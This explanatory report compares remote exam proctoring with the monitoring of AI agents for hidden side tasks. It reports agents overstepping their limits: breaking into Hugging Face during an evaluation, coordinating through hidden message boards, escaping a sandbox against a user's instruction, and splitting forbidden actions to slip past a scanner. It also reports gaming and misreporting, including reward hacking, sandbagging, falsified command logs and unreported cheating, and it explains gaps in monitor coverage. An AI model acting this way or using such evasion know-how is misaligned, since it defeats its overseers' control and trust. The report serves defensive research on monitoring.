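# What remote exam proctoring teaches about monitoring AI agents for hidden side tasks

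## How remote exams and AI agents are watched

Remote proctoring is the supervision of exams that candidates take outside the exam hall, usually at home. Software, people or both monitor the candidates through a camera, a microphone, the screen or a record of computer activity. A person who watches candidates during an exam is called an invigilator, or a proctor in the United States. Remote proctoring spread quickly when Covid-19 closed exam halls. *Examining the Examiners* (Balash, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 poll in which more than half of higher education institutions used remote proctoring services and another 23% were planning or considering it.

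AI developers now face a similar problem with agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Besides its assigned work, an agent may pursue a hidden side task, which is something its user did not ask for and that it does not disclose. In both settings, a monitor has to tell honest work from work that only looks honest. The finished work may be little help, because a student can copy a correct answer and an agent can produce a correct result while also pursuing a side task.

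Agents have already done such things outside the laboratory. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation, according to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a report by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

### Three forms of remote proctoring

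A live invigilator watches candidates over a video link while they write. The invigilator can act at once, for instance by asking a candidate to turn the camera towards the desk, but somebody has to be on duty for every hour of every exam. Other services record the session for a person to review later. The reviewer can replay a doubtful moment, though by then the exam is over. In automated flagging, software marks whatever looks suspicious in the session. Each mark, called a flag, is a reason to look but does not establish misconduct.

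Vendors sell mixtures of these. In an article it sponsored, the proctoring company Honorlock recommends combining software with people. Proctorio, another vendor, argues for automation because one exam can produce hours of footage per student, and tired or hurried reviewers may misread natural behaviour. A third company, by contrast, dropped AI-only monitoring and explained in Times Higher Education that it accuses a student only after several people have judged the case. All three companies have a product to sell, but none defends letting software alone decide that a candidate cheated.

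### One automated session, step by step

Suppose a student takes a statistics exam at home under automated proctoring. She installs a browser extension that blocks other websites during the exam, and she holds her photo ID up to the webcam so the service can check her identity. Balash and colleagues read the privacy policies of 25 proctoring services. All 25 disclosed access to the webcam, 24 disclosed access to a photo ID, and many also disclosed access to the microphone and screen recordings. Some services also track eye movements or inspect local network traffic.

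While she writes, the software logs events such as her eyes leaving the screen for a while, a voice coming through the wall, or a system notification taking focus away from the exam window. It combines these into a suspicion score for the session, using weights that vary by product, and sends her instructor the score, the recording, and the flagged moments. The instructor, or a reviewer employed by the institution or vendor, is responsible for watching those moments and deciding whether they mean anything.

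In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) sorted 52 first-year students by the suspicious events in their final-exam logs, such as copying text, losing window focus and right-clicking. Of the 52, 23 (44%) counted as high-risk, in an exam they took in a room with an invigilator present. The label is based on what the students' computers registered, which does not establish that any of the 23 cheated. An instructor who treated it as proof of cheating would be accusing nearly half the class.

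### How a monitor watches an agent

Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent a month of invoices and asks it to match them against the bank statement. The agent does this correctly and reports three unpaid invoices. Midway through, it also copies the firm's client list to a folder unrelated to the invoices, and its final report doesn't mention this. The copying is a hidden side task because the firm didn't request it and the agent concealed it. If the firm had asked for the copy, making it would have been part of the job, and if the report had mentioned it, the copying would have been unrequested but not hidden.

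This kind of silence is common in experiments. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so any agent that passed had cheated. When asked for a final report, the agents admitted the cheating in all 55 of the cheating runs. Without that request, two of the three Claude models in the study did not mention it in any of 52 runs. These agents were reward hacking, which means getting the reward or passing mark for an assigned task without doing what its author wanted. Much of the evidence on monitoring agents concerns reward hacking, but an agent with a separate side task may be harder to catch, because its assigned work can be flawless.

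The monitor is the software or model that scores a session, either an exam or an agent's run, for suspicion. For an agent, the monitor's input is the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did, in order. The accounting agent's trajectory begins with the firm's request and any standing instructions, followed by the agent's written reasoning (the text a model produces while working out what to do, also called its chain of thought), every command it issued, every result that came back, and the final report.

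It matters who keeps this record. Ghosh used a program outside the agent's reach to sign a log of every tool call, and copied the agent's files after its workspace had shut down. In a scripted demonstration, a simple judge that read the agent-side transcript missed two calls that the outside log had recorded. Not everyone gets the complete trajectory, either. Ghosh used Anthropic's public interface, which leaves out the model's reasoning by default, so the study's record doesn't include it.

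A common design then hands the trajectory to a second language model, the model-based reviewer. The prompts in *Hodoscope* (2026), a study of how to monitor AI misbehaviour, give the reviewer a rubric, the task description and the full trajectory, and require it to answer 0 for honest work or 1 for cheating. Under the rubric, the reviewer must judge what the code does and distrust the agent's own explanations. In the accounting case, the reviewer would find a copy command that the firm's request doesn't explain. It might still be wrong to object, because agents also make innocent backups, which look much the same in a log.

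An AI agent's written reasoning can show that it is cheating, if the reasoning is candid. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe a run in which OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to build a system for solving a programming problem but instead altered the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. The model's reasoning spelled out the plan, and every AI auditor they tried recognised it as cheating. But reasoning can also look innocent when an agent is misbehaving, and Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can then fail if the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

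An activation probe monitors a language model's internal computation rather than its text. As the model works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe is a small classifier that reads them. Goodfire's researchers looked for a signal of reward hacking using the difference in means. They averaged the activations over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and a new run is more suspicious the further its activations lie along it. The researchers derived the direction from simple synthetic pieces of code, and it also responded to ordinary web text about cheating and gaming a metric. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning had missed, and that they need little enough computation to run in real time.

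Goodfire sells tools of this kind, which is a reason to want replication. A probe for reward hacking is built to detect the internal traces of gaming a task, but an agent that matches the invoices properly while copying a client list is not gaming its task. It is not known whether the same direction would respond to the copying. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which the developer has but a customer such as the accounting firm normally lacks.

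People join the review late because nobody can read all the transcripts. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million of them. The Hugging Face incident alone left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Hall and Thompson recount that when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident, it had to hand most of the reading to AI systems and spent roughly $400,000 on them. AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use in-house, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

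A person usually sees a run only after a monitor has flagged it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads tool use and reasoning after a session ends and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. Like recorded proctoring, it can find the copied client list, but too late to prevent the copying. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes more automated stages, including activation probes, that OpenAI has since added before the human response.

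### Four measures of detection

Suppose the accounting firm runs its agent 100 times, and in 10 of those sessions the agent secretly copies the client list. The other 90 involve no hidden task, though some include an ordinary backup. A monitor scores all 100 sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side task | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest session | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

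Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real cases, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are real cases, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

People mix up the false positive rate and precision all the time, and the mistake is a costly one. A false positive rate of 10% sounds as if nine flags in ten were sound. In the table more than half of the flags are false, because honest sessions outnumber the others nine to one. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

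precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same monitor is used but the side task occurs in 1% of sessions instead of 10%, precision falls to about 7%, so about 13 of every 14 flags are on honest work. In a remote exam, each of those false flags puts an honest student under suspicion.

In Ghosh's study, an AI judge with the full record caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, a false positive rate of 2.5%, so 92% of its flags were correct. But cheats made up 21% of the runs in that comparison, since many of the tasks left an agent no honest way to pass. If a developer's agents rarely misbehaved, a much smaller share of the same judge's flags would be correct.

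Sensitivity also depends on the type of misconduct, so a single detection rate hides differences between types. Hall and Thompson set the false positive rate at 5% and found that the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking but only around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides how capable it is.

Filling in the table requires knowing which sessions involved real misconduct, which nobody knows in ordinary operation. The instructor and the developer see the 17 flags but not the two missed cases among the 83 unflagged sessions. One remedy is the planted case, a known instance of misconduct that a tester puts before the monitor. Researchers at the University of Twente did this by instructing student volunteers to cheat. Another remedy is the random audit, a close review of randomly chosen unflagged sessions.

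### Where exams and agents match, and where they differ

Several writers have compared AI systems with exam candidates or untrustworthy employees, though for other purposes. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, to work like the SAT or a bar exam. They complain that AI evaluation has no proctors, identity checks or appeals, and propose secret questions and sealed, logged test runs. They worry mainly about developers that train models on the test questions or publish only flattering scores, and say little about agents pursuing projects of their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses the name PROCTOR for a system that checks agents, in part with planted test cases that no honest agent can pass.

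In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) come closer to addressing concealment. They compare the covertness, access and accountability of human insiders, such as spies and fraudsters, with those of AI systems that misuse the access people have given them. They also warn that behaviour that looks alike may have very different causes. However, their evidence about humans comes from personnel security, not exams.

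No published study appears to apply findings from remote exams to hidden side tasks in AI agents. The lessons in this report are inferences from separate evidence about students and about models, and each one holds only to the extent that the two settings are alike in the respect it depends on.

| | Remote exam | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Cheating can yield a normal-looking script | A side task can accompany normal-looking work |
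| Volume | Hours of footage per candidate | Up to millions of tokens per run |
| Status of a flag | A reason to look | A reason to look |
| What the watcher sees | Part of a room, and the computer | Nearly every action, if the developer keeps the record |
| Repeating the session | Hardly possible with the same person and paper | Easy, and as often as the budget allows |
| Number of actors | Separate individuals | Possibly thousands of copies of one model |
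| Cost of a false alarm | Falls on an innocent student | Mostly reviewers' time and interrupted work |
| Punishment | A failed exam, perhaps expulsion | No clear equivalent |

An exam board sees less of a candidate than a developer can see of an AI agent. A webcam shows a face and some wall, and 61% of the 102 students whom Balash and colleagues surveyed agreed that they could still cheat if they wanted to. A developer can log every command an agent runs, but the log still has gaps comparable to the part of the room the webcam misses. It can leave things out, and the logged text may not reveal the purpose of an action.

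Developers can rerun the same model on the same tasks under different conditions, while exam researchers can't do the same with students, because sitting a paper once changes the student. Ghosh gave one Claude model the same 60 impossible tasks with and without a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. With the notice, the model stopped cheating on 15 tasks and started cheating on one. Martin and Mercer note more generally that language models are endlessly patient and that automated tests of them run very fast.

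What a developer learns about one copy of a model is evidence about all the others, which is not true of students in the same year group. But if one copy can exploit a blind spot in the monitoring, every copy can, so a hundred lapses may have a single cause, whereas an exam board could expect its candidates to differ.

The comparison between exam candidates and AI agents is weakest on punishment. A candidate who cheats can lose a grade or a degree. Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, and when they discuss deterring AI insiders, they mean deterring outsiders who might manipulate the AI. Agents do respond to being told that someone is watching, and the notice in Ghosh's experiment cut the number of cheats from 22 to 8. But in *CheatBench* (2026), which compared nine agents, those that said they suspected the test was about their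 honesty cheated no less often than the rest.

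## Deciding what to watch and finding the blind spots

A monitor can score only what reaches it. In the accounting example it caught 8 of the 10 sessions in which the agent copied the client list, but it also received every session. Suppose the firm runs another 20 sessions on a second server that nobody connected to the monitor, and the agent copies the list in 10 of them. The monitor still catches 80% of the copying in the sessions it receives, but only 8 of all 20 cases, or 40%. If a monitor has sensitivity *s*, and a share *c* of all real cases falls within its coverage, then

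share of all real cases caught = *cs*.

*c* measures coverage of misconduct, but developers can usually measure only coverage of activity. The firm could report that it monitors 100 of its 120 sessions, or 83%, while half the copying goes unmonitored. Misconduct may not be spread evenly. A student who means to cheat will favour the part of the room the webcam doesn't show, and the runs a developer leaves unmonitored may be experiments with other safeguards switched off too. A better algorithm can't detect misconduct outside the monitor's coverage, and neither can a random audit that draws only on sessions the monitor received.

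### What exam software fails to record

The makers of exam software have to guess how people will cheat. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues studied the programs that American law schools and bar examiners use in *Watching the watchers*. They write that vendors generally expect candidates to search the internet, open files or programs, or consult a device, a person or printed notes. So the software blocks the internet and unapproved programs, records sound to pick up conversation, and uses facial recognition to check that the right person sits the whole exam without looking away. Candidates can still cheat by any method that none of these controls blocks or detects.

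When a candidate reads notes outside the camera's view, the webcam records at most a change in gaze. The software therefore has to treat looking away as a sign of reading, but honest people also look away when they think. Burgess and colleagues mention earlier proposals for 360-degree cameras, which would narrow this gap by filming the rest of the room, which may be the candidate's bedroom.

A second device records activity in its own log, which the exam software doesn't have. The software would not record the suspicious events that Akçapınar counted if a student did the same things on a phone. A single computer can have the same blind spot if it runs a separate computing environment that the exam software cannot inspect.

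When a candidate uses an impostor or a helper, the monitor lacks evidence of who is doing the work. Examplify, the program with the largest share of the law school market, compares the candidate's face with a stored photograph before the exam and, if the educator chooses, during it. This may expose an impostor but not a helper sending messages from elsewhere. Burgess and colleagues found that Examplify's facial recognition performed much worse than the best available systems and that its error rates differed between racial groups. These errors can let an impostor through or put an honest candidate under suspicion.

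Assistance software escapes notice when neither the screen recording nor the record of running programs shows it. The AI assistants of 2025 and 2026 make this gap more serious because they can write a new answer for each candidate. Burgess and colleagues, who wrote before such assistants were common, pointed out that law exam answers run to several pages, so a copy of another student's answer would stand out at once. A newly written answer has no original to compare it with, so the finished script can't be used to catch what the recording missed.

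Burgess and colleagues thought law students were more likely to message friends during the exam, or to get or predict the questions and write their answers beforehand. Even perfect cameras would be of little use against prepared answers, because most of that cheating happens before the recording starts.

Nobody has a reliable count of these cases. A candidate whose cheating left no signal is recorded as honest, so the documented cases over-represent clumsy cheating. Burgess and colleagues cite two studies that offer indirect and conflicting evidence. In one, eight professors at a single university concluded that a significant number of their students seemed to have gained an advantage despite the proctoring software. In the other, 582 people took a cognitive test either in an exam hall or under remote proctoring, and the two groups scored about the same. But eight professors is a small sample,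 and people probably have less reason to cheat on a test taken for research than on a licensing exam.

The security analysis gives firmer evidence about what the software could prevent. Burgess and colleagues reverse-engineered the four programs used by more than 90% of the 180 law schools they surveyed and by every state bar that held remote exams. They tested each program against three hypothetical cheaters: a law student, a law student with some computer science training, and an expert reverse engineer. Some weaknesses were harder to exploit than others, but they concluded that cheaters could trivially bypass the protections on every platform. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not test the vendors' servers, so their conclusion doesn't cover checks that vendors might run there.

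Most of the programs were nevertheless intrusive. They installed a service with full access to the user's activities, and the researchers found that one vendor's servers received logs from before the exam. This access did not close the gaps, partly because the software ran on a computer owned by the person it was monitoring. A monitor that shares a computer with an agent has the same weakness.

### The Hugging Face incident

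The blind spots in exam proctoring have counterparts in agent monitoring. A run with no monitor attached is like activity outside the camera's view, a server outside the developer's control is like a second device, and other agents can act as helpers. OpenAI encountered all three at once in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents rarely gave up even when a task looked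 impossible. Some reached the internet through a shared service for installing software, and left one another messages there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for anything that would help them pass.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the main motive as looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they already knew how to produce the secret string but thought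 the scorer might check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in the string.

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning on many of its main training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. It also states that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, so this tests it on a case its designers already knew, and METR's investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards. The claim is still plausible, because one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised, and any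 monitor that read this should have flagged it.

Some warnings reached people. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages. They advised that there was no need to stop it. When the overloaded service failed a week later, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Wider monitoring would not have fixed that part of the problem, since the people who saw the signals either misjudged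 them or did not pass them on.

The agents' cooperation created a different kind of blind spot. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Such a run can look like an honest failure when read alone. Wijk and colleagues could make sense of it only by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and its recipients often delegated parts of the work again. A monitor that scores each trajectory separately may find suspicious moments, but it can't detect how large the project is.

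Some of the agents' work also took place outside the record. They used a machine that another company's customer had rented from a cloud provider, and they exchanged some files through outside services. In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found places where the command shown was not the one the agent had run. Every case they found was a small test, and the agents' preparations for these substitutions remained visible. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding. A developer can avoid having to rely on the transcripts alone by keeping a second record that the agent cannot reach, as Ghosh did.

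*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. One of its main aims was to estimate how much agent activity the monitoring covered. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached the stronger models through OpenAI's general programming interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94% of activity, with a good deal of uncertainty. A monitor did not necessarily read every eligible run. The worst misconduct OpenAI has reported took place in an evaluation, at a time when nearly all of its coding traffic was eligible for monitoring.

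OpenAI has since changed the rule. It now requires reasoning to be monitored in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. Coverage now depends on a model's capability, so a research prototype is no longer exempt just because nobody plans to release it.

### When only the sequence looks wrong

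A monitor can cover the right run but examine it in pieces that are too small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the user told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results publicly.

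In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A scanner that checked individual actions blocked its first attempt. The model then split the forbidden action into steps that could each pass as acceptable and didn't contain what the scanner was looking for.

The model wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. This report defines that as a disclosed side task, so the episode is weak evidence about secretive agents. It does show that a control can fail while the evidence is plainly visible in another channel. The scanner checked actions one at a time, and the explanation was in the text around them.

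OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the agent's trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

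The missed actions give some reason for caution about that judgement. In one, the model explored its user's machines and tried to reach those of other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the reruns did not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and reports no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

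OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. One part of the company had learned to review whole trajectories while another part was running evaluations with no reasoning monitor.

Exam reviewers face a milder version of the problem. An instructor who receives a folder of flagged moments sees a glance, a pause and a burst of typing, each innocent by itself. The same sequence recurring at every question may mean something, but the instructor has to watch the whole session to notice it. Even then, the instructor can't tell from one candidate's recording that ten others followed the same pattern. Likewise, reviewing an agent's whole trajectory would have exposed the long-running model, but an investigator had to compare many trajectories to understand the message board.

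### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Exam boards have nothing like an agent's written reasoning. A recording may show that a student looked left, but not why. An agent may state its purpose outright in its reasoning, which matters most when the action is ambiguous, like copying the client list.

Researchers have long known that this advantage might not last. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper whose co-authors included Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of watching agents. Written reasoning worked well for this purpose during the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents readily falsified the record of their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed that the scorer would not read it.

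Less than two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported mostly worse results. It compares monitors that read only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. The researchers scored each monitor on how well it both caught real cases and cleared innocent ones. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and those that read both generally did worse too. Only the monitors limited to actions improved, and part of that gain came from a test in which Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

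Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is often short and sometimes empty, and when the researchers compared passages of equal length, much of the difference disappeared, but not all of it. In a coding test where both models cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same thing as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that searches for admissions will find fewer of them.

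Astra can also solve harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a problem each model could solve this way, expressing difficulty in minutes. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6. If a model can do a side task without written reasoning, a monitor may have no reasoning about that task to inspect.

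Another test measured how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by writing it all in lower case. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A model that can do this when asked won't necessarily do it unprompted to deceive a monitor, but the ability makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocence than it was.

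How much the loss matters depends on what the agent is hiding. OpenAI gave Astra real coding tasks along with a secret instruction to sabotage a safeguard, for example by disabling monitoring. Monitors that read only the reasoning often missed the sabotage. A monitor built for the test, which could read the full trajectory, caught almost all of it because the sabotage required an action and the trajectory recorded that action. The system OpenAI actually uses did less well because it sometimes failed to give the case the top priority that calls in the security team.

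Sandbagging leaves no such trace, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a real mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first stage of the working system, which read the full trajectory, caught close to none from either model. A model's reasoning may be the only text that helps a monitor detect sandbagging, and developers can no longer rely on it to reveal deliberate errors.

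One experiment suggests that difficult side tasks are hard to hide. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while writing software, and to hide the answer in its code. The problems were too difficult to solve without written working, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the side task. But the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, a hint that a developer watching for an unknown side task would not have.

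OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that told the model to evade. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but a model that had become harder to monitor would also draw fewer flags, and the count alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as "deeply worried" by the trend.

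For now, it makes sense to keep reading the agent's reasoning and to treat an admission of a side task as strong evidence, but not to treat the lack of one as evidence either way. Activation probes might catch some side tasks that the reasoning doesn't mention, since probes don't depend on what the model writes.

### A coverage checklist

Anyone building or judging a monitoring system can check its coverage before looking at any detection rate. The best starting point is a list of everything that can run the model, drawn from computing or billing records rather than the monitor's own logs, which omit any run that never reached the monitor. If a gap can't be closed, the remaining choice is to restrict what the agent can do there.

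| Decision | What to check | Gap it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs | Training, evaluations and unreleased prototypes appear on the list, as well as everyday use | A whole category with no monitor |
| Which runs | Coverage figures are separate for each category, and runs with safeguards turned off come first | A high average that conceals a risky exception |
| Which channels | The monitor receives reasoning, commands, results and messages to other agents | Evidence in a channel that nobody reads |
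| Which channels | At least one copy of the record is beyond the agent's reach | A log that the agent has altered |
| Which channels | For each type of misconduct, someone has named the channel where it would show | Sandbagging, which may show in none |
| Which time span | Review covers the whole trajectory and can compare related runs | Harmless steps that add up, or shared projects |
| Which time span | Review includes files left by earlier runs and processes that outlive the current one | Help prepared in advance, or activity after the agent has finished |

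## Testing detection with known cases

A monitor that receives every session can still miss misconduct, and its flags do not show how often it does. If the agent had copied the client list in 24 of the 83 unflagged sessions instead of 2, the accounting firm would see the same 17 flags, but the monitor's sensitivity would be 25% (8 of 32) instead of 80% (8 of 10).

With planted cases, the tester knows in advance which sessions contain misconduct. The firm could stage 50 sessions in which an agent copies the client list. If the monitor flags 40 of them, its sensitivity to that kind of copying is about 80%. But the test doesn't show how well the monitor detects kinds of misconduct the firm didn't think to stage.

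A random audit can turn up any kind of misconduct the auditor recognises, but real cases are rare. If 2 of the firm's 83 unflagged sessions contain copying and it audits 10 of the 83, it has only a 23% chance of finding at least one of them. If one unflagged session in 1,000 hides misconduct, the firm has to audit about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Measuring detection of known tricks therefore takes less work with planted cases, but the firm still needs audits because nothing else protects against unknown tricks.

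### The Twente experiment

The University of Twente in the Netherlands tested exam software with planted cases during the pandemic. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues described the test in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021). They recruited 30 volunteers from the university's 720 computer science undergraduates and paid them to sit a mock exam in a first-year subject they had all already taken.

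The researchers asked six of the students to cheat using methods of their own, and told them who the other cheaters were so that they could compare ideas. They asked the six to focus on technical methods, because an earlier informal trial had shown that the software could hardly ever detect cheat sheets. Another five students had to be honest but act nervous by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The remaining 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

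Proctorio gave each recording a suspicion level from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as high by default. It also counted abnormalities, which are ways a student differed from the group. Six staff members, who didn't know which students were cheating, then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per student.

| | Cheating students (6) | Honest students (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Proctorio | 0 | 0 |
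| Suspected by staff | 1 | 1 |

Proctorio flagged nobody, so it missed all six cheaters. It also didn't flag any honest students, including the five nervous ones, but this doesn't show that it can tell them from cheaters. Under the default settings, the highest level for any recording was 51, and that recording came from an honest student.

An accuracy score would have hidden this failure. Proctorio classified the 24 honest students correctly but missed all 6 cheaters, so its accuracy was 80%. If only one candidate in 50 had cheated, software that flagged nobody would have been 98% accurate. An accuracy figure from a laboratory or vendor means little unless it comes with separate results for cheaters and honest candidates.

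The student whom staff caught had been locked out of the exam several times while trying to switch screens. Staff also suspected one honest student, so half of their suspicions were wrong. Their result is not an independent test of human reviewers, though, because how closely they looked depended on the software. They were supposed to watch a recording in full if its level was above 30, check the marked peaks if it was between 21 and 30, and otherwise only sample it. Staff caught one of the three cheaters whose recordings they were supposed to watch in full, and none of the other three, whose levels were 25 or less. In practice, the reviewers found whole recordings so tedious that they all ended up clicking through the highlights.

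Much of the cheating was out of view of both the software and the staff. Three students looked things up in a separate computing environment on the same computer. Proctorio detected the odd screen size this produced, but it detected the same thing on many honest students' computers. Two others got help over voice calls that did not register as abnormal sound. The sixth used paper notes and a phone, and the reviewers pointed out that a laptop camera shows nothing below the chest. Students' scans of their rooms didn't help much because they were often blurred or left out the desk.

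### Retuning the software with hindsight

Bergmans and colleagues then tried to find settings that would have worked. They judged the settings by a recommendation from the technical university in Eindhoven that staff should always review the 20% of recordings with the highest suspicion levels. Under the default settings, that group included one of the six cheaters, about as many as a random 20% of the students would include on average (1.2).

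The researchers made two new profiles, one giving more weight to sound and the other to keystrokes and copying. They designed both to expose the known cheaters while sparing the honest students. These profiles moved two more cheaters into the top fifth, but the staff reviewers had already cleared both. Finally, the researchers looked for a separate profile to expose each cheater. No combination of settings worked for three of the six, in one case because the student's head and eye movements were too similar to everyone else's.

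Success in this exercise would have meant little, because a monitor tuned on the same cases used to score it tends to look better than it is. A fair score needs fresh cases. The failures are more informative. The researchers knew whom they were looking for and still couldn't find a setting that exposed half of the cheaters, so Proctorio's measurements probably did not contain enough evidence against them. An instructor can't fix that by making the software stricter.

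The sample has limits. These students were better with computers than most, and they could help one another. Student opinion of proctoring at Twente was overwhelmingly negative, so some volunteers may have been eager to beat the software. With no grade at stake, they may also have been calmer than real cheaters, although the researchers thought that being paid made them take their roles seriously. The study is therefore weak evidence about typical candidates, but the informal trial with cheat sheets suggests that low-tech cheating would not have been much easier to catch.

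Controlled tests like this one are rare. Bergmans and colleagues knew of only two others, run at their own university in 2016 and 2017, which found that students could get round both of the products tested. Other researchers mostly compare exam scores with and without proctoring. Scores may drop under proctoring because fewer people cheat or because the camera makes honest students anxious. In either case, an exam board can't tell from the drop what share of the remaining cheaters it catches.

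### What six cases can show

If a monitor's true sensitivity is *s*, and its successes and failures are independent, the chance that it misses six planted cases in a row is

(1 − *s*)⁶.

If the software's sensitivity were 46%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of missing all six cheaters, which is the cutoff for the upper end of the usual 95% interval. Catching none of six is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity between 0 and about 46%. For the staff reviewers, who caught one of six, the interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. Bergmans and colleagues put the software's sensitivity very close to zero. That may be right, but the six cases alone support only the weaker claim that software of this kind would probably miss more than half of such cheaters. They also don't establish that staff are better than the software at catching cheaters, because the two intervals largely overlap.

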